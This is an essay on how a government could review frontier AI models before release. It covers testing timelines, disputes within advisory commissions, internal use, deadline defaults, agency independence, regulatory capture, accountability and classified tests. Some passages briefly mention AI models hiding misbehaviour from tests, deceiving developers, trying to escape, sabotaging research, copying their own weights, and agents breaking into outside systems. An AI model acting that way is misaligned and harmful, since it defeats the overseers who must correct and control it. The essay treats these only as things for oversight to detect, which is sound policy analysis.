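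One way to learn more is to train copies of the model to misbehave in secret and count how many the test catches. If the laboratory catches 8 of 10 copies, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is 44% to 97%. If it catches 32 of 40, the interval narrows to 64% to 91%, which settles the agency's question for dangers of that kind. A real model might hide its behaviour in ways the altered copies don't, so the commission would have to judge how far the result applies to the real model. The agency could allow one ten-day extension for this work, and let vetted customers use the model in the meantime if the commission thought that safe enough.

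In another version of the review, the laboratory does its job well but the commission splits five to four. The majority thinks the safeguards will hold, while the minority thinks they will fail once customers connect the model to their own tools, a setup the laboratory did not test. Both groups sign one opinion that states the disagreement. The agency asks the laboratory to attach some common tools to the model and repeat the attacks between days 49 and 54, which leaves the agency six days to decide.

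The commission's members might instead disagree about something no laboratory could test in a week, such as how many criminals would bother to use the model. The agency would then decide by the deadline and explain which estimate it relied on. A split should not automatically pause the deadline, because a few members could then delay any model by dissenting.

The agency may also overrule a unanimous commission. Suppose the commission recommends releasing the model only to vetted customers, and the agency wants to allow a general release because a competitor's downloadable model can already carry out the same attacks. If the commission knew about the competitor's model, the agency may be giving more weight to what customers would lose by waiting, and it can state that reason and make its decision.

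If the commission did not know, the agency is relying on new evidence and should send the argument back by day 55, giving the members three days to reply. They might answer that the competitor's model needs expensive hardware or fails at the hardest part of the attack. The agency can still overrule them on day 60, but it publishes their reply with its decision. It should also name a result that would change its mind, such as a rise in attacks by people who had no access to the competitor's model.

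### Ways to save time

The laboratory could start testing while the developer is still training the model. It would learn which dangers to focus on and could build the right tests in advance. If that halved the formal testing stage, the review would take 46 days instead of 60. But later training can add abilities or weaken safeguards, so the laboratory would still have to test the finished version. It would also have to protect the developer's secrets for months instead of weeks.

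Continuous access goes further, because testers who follow the model from training to release don't have to learn about it from scratch. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But people who spend a year with a development team may come to share its assumptions. An agency could use their knowledge to speed up the tests but ask someone else to judge the results.

Small updates could get a review of about a week, in which the laboratory repeats a standard set of tests and looks for differences. Somebody has to define which updates count as small. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would require a new public report when a developer deploys a model with a "substantial modification", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If developers classify their own updates, they will be tempted to call most of them small.

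Several minor updates can also add up to a major one. Suppose an update gets a full review only if it raises a hacking score by at least five percentage points. Ten updates that each add three points would raise the score by 30 points without triggering a full review. The laboratory should therefore compare each update with the last version that had a full review.

Automatic triggers for reopening a review save officials from debating each case. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act would require reports of unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer, even if no harm followed. An agency could reopen a review after any of these events, or when a developer gives the model new tools or weakens a safeguard, or when researchers find a cheap way to make the model more capable.

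A score is harder to use as a trigger because it varies by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at each of 100 tasks half the time. If the laboratory runs the test twice without changing the model, the second score will be at least five points higher about a quarter of the time. A rise of at least 15 points would happen by chance about 2% of the time, but a trigger set that high would miss smaller real improvements. The laboratory can run more tasks before calling for a full review. This takes a few days of computing and may avoid a 60-day delay.

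Developers can also train a model to stay just below a trigger they know about. The executive order's secret benchmark avoids this, but the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that it can leave developers unsure whether their model is covered. A sensible compromise is to publish the subjects and the threshold but keep the test questions secret.

All these methods replace part of the full review with a guess about which models need it. An agency can check its guesses by running the complete tests on a few randomly chosen small updates after release. If the tests often find serious problems, the agency's definition of a small update is too broad.

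### Models used inside the developer

A review that begins shortly before release misses what the developer has already done with the model. Suppose the developer in the example finished training 45 days before submission and gave its engineers the model immediately. They would have used it for 105 days by the time the agency decided. An AI system can cause harm before it goes on sale, as the agents that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 did.

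Delaying a release may even widen the gap between what a developer can do and what outsiders know about it. While the agency reviews the model, the developer can use it to write code and run experiments for a more capable successor. If the agency approves the model on day 60, the developer might already have a more dangerous one.

Amodei's proposed waiting period and the 14-day wait Anthropic has already adopted are both meant to address this problem. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears, in which case six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could grow.

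The length of the wait matters less if nobody examines the model during it. Two weeks is enough to run existing tests for attempts to escape, sabotage research or copy the model's own weights, but probably not enough to build new tests for an unfamiliar ability. Anthropic can still use the model for other work during those two weeks, and that work could expose outside systems to the same dangers.

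Some American proposals would give the government more information about internal use. The definition of catastrophic risk in *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives) covers the development, storage and use of a model by its developer, as well as its deployment. The Great American AI Act would require a confidential way to report catastrophic risks from internal use. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation to give the federal government more information about AI's role in building new models.

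Reports would help an agency see a problem but wouldn't stop a dangerous experiment, so the agency could add a review of perhaps 14 days when training ends. The laboratory would check the model's containment, internet access and monitoring before the developer gave it to large numbers of staff. Most questions about customers could wait for the 60-day review. If the law also required a 60-day wait before the model could help build its successor, the developer could submit the model at the start of that wait and lose no additional time.

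### When the deadline passes

If the agency has not decided by day 60, the law can treat its silence as consent to the release or as refusal. Warner's bill comes close to treating it as consent. King & Spalding point out that the bill would not make a release depend on the NSA finishing its tests and has no process for settling disagreements about the results.

Warner's bill would treat a developer differently if it failed to provide access on time. That developer could owe the bill's daily fine for as long as the model was available without the NSA's guidance. The fine could keep growing after the developer handed the model over, while the NSA was still writing the guidance. The developer could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days of a warning.

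Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the daily fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as applying while a model operates "without government clearance". If the final law worked that way, failing to answer a developer would have the same effect as refusing clearance, because the developer could not afford the daily fines for long.

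Each rule gives someone a reason to delay. If silence means consent, a developer gains by answering the laboratory's questions slowly. The law can prevent this by stopping the clock while the developer owes information, as the European Medicines Agency does. If silence means refusal, officials have little reason to hurry, since the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a useful product that arrived late. Naming the official who must sign each decision and publishing every missed deadline would put some pressure on them.

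The FDA uses both rules. A company can begin its first trial of a drug in people 30 days after applying unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. A small trial exposes few people, and the company can stop it. An AI law could follow the same principle by treating the agency's silence as consent for minor updates, but as refusal for a model that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

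The law could allow sales of the example model to vetted customers on day 61 and keep the general release on hold. Suppose again that the chance of danger is 10%, the harm would be 100, and a full delay would lose 5 in benefits. A general release has an expected harm of 10. If vetted customers bring a tenth of the danger and half of the benefit, the limited release has an expected harm of 1 and loses 2.5 in benefits because other customers must wait. Its total loss is 3.5, compared with 10 for a general release and 5 for a full delay.

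That advantage depends on effective vetting. If the limited release carried a third of the danger instead of a tenth, its total cost would be about 5.8, and waiting would be better. An agency that expects to miss deadlines should therefore test its vetting in advance, for example by submitting fake applications that should be refused.

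## Keeping the bodies independent and answerable

A review that finishes on time can still fail if testers cannot report results their superiors dislike, or if nobody has to answer for a bad decision. Governments have trouble securing both independence and accountability, because protecting experts from pressure usually also shields them from the people who would demand an explanation.

### The White House and the US testing centre

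The US government's AI testing centre, CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

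Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, in a story that ABC News carried on 8 November. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worried that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry, though nobody has produced evidence that this has happened.

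Supporters of the move reasonably argue that working close to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needs both, since it has a small budget and no permanent director. A worrying result is also more useful if it quickly reaches somebody who can act on it.

An informal reporting line is still a poor way to get these benefits. A formal transfer would leave a public record of who gives the centre its instructions. With an informal line, the Commerce Secretary remains formally responsible while White House officials may be directing the work, so Congress can't easily tell whom to question. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director must also consult the holders of Kratsios's and Cairncross's posts when choosing the threshold for covered models, so the two could influence both the threshold and the centre's measurements.

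The halt in publication may matter more than the reporting line. When a laboratory regularly publishes its methods and scores, outsiders can notice a missing result or a later test that contradicts an earlier one. Once it stops publishing, they can't tell whether somebody has told the staff to keep quiet or the staff are overworked. Congress could require the centre to list every model within 30 days of testing it, with the test's date and subject. Officials could still withhold the results, but one of them would have to sign a written reason.

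### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

A government can also change the advice it gets by changing the advisers. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Its recommendations have unusual legal force because private insurers and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, must cover the vaccines it recommends, as the government explained in *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026). A federal programme that buys vaccines for children also uses the committee's list.

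On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the US vaccine advisory committee, and two days later he began appointing new ones. The new committee weakened the recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. In January 2026 the health department bypassed even this committee and cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, on the advice of three other health officials.

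Medical organisations sued, and in March a federal judge largely agreed with them. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Murphy (2026) wrote that Kennedy had skipped the rigorous screening previously used for candidates. Federal law requires an advisory committee to be "fairly balanced" in its members' views and the functions it performs, and ACIP's own charter calls for expertise in vaccines or immunisation. Murphy found that only six of the committee's 15 members at the time appeared to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. He blocked 13 of the appointees and the new childhood schedule, and suspended the committee's disputed votes. The order was preliminary, so it was based on who was likely to win and was not a final judgment.

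The government appealed only the part about the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the order kept ACIP from meeting, because a court might block any replacements too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why the law allowed or justified blocking the appointees. ACIP had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

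Kennedy dismissed the old committee in a day, but getting a court order against the new one took 280 days. A developer releasing models at Google DeepMind's autumn 2026 pace could release about 23 in that time. The order also left the country without a working committee, because a court can stop a badly chosen panel but has no good way to appoint a better one.

An AI advisory commission would be safer if the legislature wrote the members' qualifications into law instead of leaving them to a charter that the department can revise. Staggered terms would stop one official from filling every seat at once, but only if that official couldn't dismiss everyone first. Murphy's reasoning depended mainly on who the new members were, so it would do little to help qualified advisers if a minister replaced them with other qualified advisers whose opinions were more convenient. A government can also leave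 the members in place and narrow what they may examine, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with its reactor advisers after Executive Order 14300.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to protect the heads of many American regulators by giving them fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason. The Federal Trade Commission's five commissioners, for example, served seven-year terms, and the president could remove one early only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued. The ABA Journal described the dismissals as part of a wider campaign to replace the leaders of independent agencies with loyalists.

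In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the commissioners' protection from removal and overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to provide it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who can't be responsible for the officials using that power unless he can remove them. The Federal Trade Commission uses executive power when it writes binding rules, rules on violations in its own proceedings and sues companies on behalf of the United States. The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention the power to remove officials, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

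An American AI agency that could write binding rules, fine developers or block a release would almost certainly be exercising executive power as the Court defines it, so the president could dismiss its leaders at any time. Fixed terms would still have some value, because officials need the Senate's approval to serve another term, but they would no longer protect them from dismissal mid-term.

The Court left several questions open. It noted that some offices have no executive power, and it cited an earlier case that distinguished bringing lawsuits from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". It also kept the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, out of its ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court relied on the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency couldn't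 claim. In a separate decision that day, which Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls narrow, the Court held that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before dismissing her. The *Slaughter* ruling may also affect civil service job protections, which probably matter more to the scientists who run the tests than any rule about their director.

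This gives American lawmakers a legal reason to divide the work. If one agency both tests models and decides on releases, the president can dismiss its head. The director of a laboratory that only measures, or the members of a commission that only advises, might still have protected terms, but this is uncertain because the Court did not rule on such bodies. Giving advice more legal weight could weaken the case for protecting the advisers. If a commission's recommendation automatically kept a model off the market, much as ACIP's recommendations bind insurers, a court might decide that its members were using executive power too.

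Congress can still control how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present (a quorum) or more than a simple majority of votes. Suppose an AI agency had five commissioners, three from the president's party, and needed four votes to allow the release of a model that had failed a test. At least one commissioner from the other party would have to agree.

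But a president who can dismiss commissioners can also leave the agency without a quorum, making it unable to decide on models by the legal deadline. This would clear every waiting model for release if the law treats a missed deadline as approval, or block them all if it treats one as refusal. Congress would have to choose the quorum and the default together, perhaps letting a career official make temporary decisions while the agency had too few members.

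### When separate bodies are harder to capture

Companies can put pressure on regulators too. In 1999 the French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort published a mathematical model of when splitting a regulator protects against capture. In their model, a company knows things about its costs that the government does not. Regulators can discover some of this information and may hide it in return for favours. A single regulator with all the information can gain a lot by hiding it. If two regulators each have only part of it and neither knows what the other will report, each can gain less, and the government can keep both honest with smaller rewards. Splitting would bring no such benefit if the regulators were already honest.

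Similarly, suppose an AI developer gains $10 million if it can release a dangerous model, and the agency will block the model if anyone reports the danger. One laboratory does all the testing and finds the danger. The developer would pay the laboratory up to $10 million to stay silent, so the laboratory's expected penalty for hiding the result has to exceed $10 million to deter it.

Suppose a second team tests the model separately and has a 60% chance of finding and reporting the danger. If the first laboratory keeps quiet, the developer has only a 40% chance of getting its $10 million, so the laboratory's silence is worth $4 million to the developer. An expected penalty of $4.1 million, less than half of what was needed before, is then enough to keep the laboratory honest.

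The example assumes that the two teams gather their own evidence, report to the agency separately and do not make deals with each other. If a go-between knew that both teams had found the danger, the developer could offer each team $4.5 million. That is more than the $4.1 million each expected to lose, and the developer would still be $1 million better off. A promise of future contracts or jobs would have the same effect as a bribe and would be much harder to prove.

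The laboratory, commission and agency described here mostly work one after another rather than side by side, so if the laboratory hides a result, the commission never sees it. Suppose each body independently has a 10% chance of being captured, meaning that it would suppress a particular warning. The chance that at least one of the three would suppress it is then about 27%.

| Arrangement | Chance that the warning gets lost |
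|---|---|
| One body does everything | 10% |
| The warning must pass through three bodies in turn | 27% |
| Two bodies can each deliver the warning directly | 1% |

In the second row, the warning survives only if all three bodies are honest, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Adding bodies to a chain therefore makes suppression more likely unless the evidence can also travel by another route. A law could provide another route by letting the laboratory publish its report without anyone's permission and giving outside evaluators the right to write directly to the agency and the commission.

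The last row also depends on the two bodies being captured independently. If one minister can dismiss the heads of both, one decision can silence both, and the risk could again be as high as 10%. In this respect, the best second laboratory for the United States may be a foreign one. No American president can replace the director of the British institute, although the institute does depend on developers for access.

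### Everyone had a part in it

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the outcome. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Alexander Hamilton, one of the Constitution's early defenders, had warned that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", and the Supreme Court cited his warning in arguing for one responsible president. The same could happen when several bodies review one AI model.

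Responsibility is also of little use unless somebody can enforce it. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, an agency that publishes a decision but never has to answer questions about it is transparent but not fully accountable.

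Suppose an agency approves a model for general release, and criminals later connect it to their own tools and shut down a hospital's computers. The testing laboratory, the advisory commission and the agency would each have a plausible defence.

| Body | What its staff might say | Record that would test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | "We submitted the model and passed every test." | A log of each version and of any later changes |
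| Laboratory | "We reported that we hadn't tested outside tools." | The signed report, with its list of untested uses |
| Advisory commission | "We relied on the laboratory's results." | The members' questions, estimates and dissents |
| Agency | "We followed the experts' advice." | The reasons for the decision and any unanswered warnings |

All of these statements could be true. Thompson wanted to hold officials personally responsible for what they contributed, if they could have known better and acted otherwise. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top regardless of what that person knew or could have done. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that gives no individual much reason to act differently next time.

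The failure in the hospital case happened mostly because nobody had the task of testing the model with outside tools. A law could deal with such cases by making the agency responsible for any job it has not assigned to someone else. Before approving a release, the agency's head would sign a list of the known gaps in the evidence and state why each one was acceptable. The laboratory would still be at fault if it had left a gap off the list it sent to the agency.

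### Signatures, reasons and dissents

Having a named scientist sign the laboratory's report is the easiest remedy. Investigators then know whom to ask about it, and the scientist has a reason to object if a manager changes a conclusion. But people who fear blame may add so many qualifications that the report becomes useless. Senior officials can also leave junior ones to sign for decisions they did not make. Separate signatures for the measurements, the interpretation and the decision would help, each from someone who actually controls that part.

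A duty to give reasons makes it harder for an agency to ignore advice without anyone noticing. But officials can write reasons for almost anything, and in the case of aducanumab their reasons included an argument that the advisers had never considered. A useful rule would make the agency answer each main point of the advice and name the evidence that changed its mind.

Published dissents record what people knew at the time. After the attack on the hospital, a dissent warning about outside tools would show that the danger was foreseeable. But if one member of a nine-member commission dissents from every approval, one of those dissents will probably look wise after any accident. Reviewers should also look at the dissenter's other warnings, including those that came to nothing, before concluding that the majority was careless.

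### Audits and courts

These records are useful only if somebody reads them. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term, so after *Trump v. Slaughter* oversight is safer there than in an executive agency. Each year, auditors could select ten model reviews at random and follow each one from the first test to the final decision to see whether the laboratory's warnings reached the people who signed the decision.

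Auditors usually arrive long after a decision and can only recommend changes. They may lack the skill to tell a good jailbreak test from a bad one, so they would need technical staff or help from a laboratory that took no part in the review. Members of Congress also choose many of the subjects the GAO examines, and a majority may not want to embarrass a president of its own party.

Courts, unlike auditors, can suspend a decision. They are better at judging whether an agency followed the law than whether its science was right. Murphy said that courts generally defer to an agency's scientific assessments, and he looked mainly at the members' qualifications and the legal procedure. A court could similarly review whether an AI agency had consulted its commission and answered its advice, without deciding how likely the model was to help an attacker.

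Even a narrow case takes time. Georgetown Law's online record of the vaccine case, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v. Kennedy et al*, listed 23 major filings on appeal, the latest from September 2026. Suing can also be easier for developers than for the public, because a developer that can't sell its model has an obvious loss, while people the model might harm usually can't identify themselves in advance. If only developers can sue, officials learn that refusing a model is more likely to bring a lawsuit than approving one.

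The vaccine case suggests a partial solution. Murphy let the medical organisations sue because the committee's work directly affected them. A legislature could give hospitals, power companies and similar organisations the right to sue an AI agency that skips a required step. The legislature could also require these challenges to be filed within 14 days and limit them to procedure, so that lawsuits don't delay every release.

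### A separate accident investigator

After an accident, the regulator has a reason to protect its own decision and might prefer to avoid questions that a separate investigator can ask. After the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumptions about pilots' reactions that the aviation regulator had accepted.

When the board makes a recommendation to the transport department, the secretary has to reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body without regulatory powers, but the rate weights minor and major changes equally and doesn't show how long they took.

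The board's experience with railways shows that an investigator can find the right answer and still wait decades for somebody with the power to act on it. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board recommended automatic systems that stop a train when the driver makes a mistake. Congress did not require such systems until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. In the meantime, by the board's count, the technology could have prevented more than 150 accidents, which killed more than 300 people.

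The law also keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies and staff have less reason to fear its conclusions. The manufacturer's engineers can help establish the facts because they know the machine best, but the board alone determines the cause. A body investigating AI accidents would need a similar arrangement, since outsiders would struggle to understand a developer's systems without help from its staff.

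In 2026 the organisations involved in the worst AI incidents largely investigated themselves or chose their investigator. OpenAI brought in METR after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the British institute examined the failure of its own cyber evaluation. Both investigations produced detailed public reports, so this can work. But a company that chooses its investigator influences which questions the investigator asks, and another company might not hire one.

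In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security launched the Cyber Safety Review Board, a small investigator for computer security modeled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board. In 2024 it published a harsh report finding that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. The board couldn't compel companies to hand over evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

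An AI investigator should therefore have its own law and budget, the power to demand logs, and a rule that developers must preserve the exact version of a model involved in a serious incident. It should not issue licences or impose penalties. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, even the transport board's independence is in doubt. Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The transport board also hears appeals from pilots who lose their licences, so an AI board that only investigated and reported would have a stronger argument that the president cannot dismiss its members at will, though a court might still reject it.

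### Secret tests and trade secrets

Most of these remedies depend on someone outside the agency seeing the evidence. Classifying the tests can prevent that, even in a lawsuit. A court may be able to read the evidence privately, but the other side's experts usually can't respond to it. Officials can also use classification to hide an embarrassing mistake, and outsiders have no direct way to tell that from a legitimate secret.

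Trade secrets cause similar problems, because the details a developer keeps private can determine whether a test result is meaningful. For instance, if a developer trained its model on questions very similar to those in the test, a good score is weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

Agencies rarely have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Secret material | Danger of publishing it | What an agency could publish |
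|---|---|---|
| A working attack on a model | Criminals could copy it | The type of attack, the effort it took and whether the developer has fixed the flaw |
| Current test questions | Developers could train models on them | The subjects, the number of attempts, the test's error rates and some retired questions |
| Details of a model's training | Competitors could copy them | Whether the model saw similar questions in training, and who checked |
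| A classified threshold | Developers could train models to stay just below it | How many models officials tested, how many crossed the threshold and who decided |

Even a monthly count can reveal something about a developer if no other developer released a model that month, so an agency might publish such figures every six months instead. It could also set a date for reviewing each secret. A software flaw may stop being dangerous a few weeks after everyone has installed the fix, while a method that would help build a biological weapon may have to stay secret indefinitely.

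The people who check secret material must be independent and have security clearances. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors could supply some of them. The Federation acknowledges that using the centres would take extra time and money, but considers both manageable. A few members of an advisory commission could also have clearances and tell the public whether they agreed with a classified finding, even if they couldn't say why.

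Reviewers with security clearances may become reluctant to criticise the agency that controls their access. The law could let them appeal to a judge if they lost a clearance after a critical report, and could guarantee that they can take concerns to the congressional intelligence committees. Those committees can question officials in private, but they have few technical staff and many other programmes to watch, so they would probably need the reviewers to tell them which tests deserve attention.

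After an accident, an agency can also show that nobody has rewritten a secret report. On the day of its decision, it would publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the report's full text. Changing even one word produces a different code. An investigator who received the report could recalculate the code and compare the two. A match would prove that the text had not changed since the day of the decision, but a cleared expert would still have to read the report to judge whether it was right.
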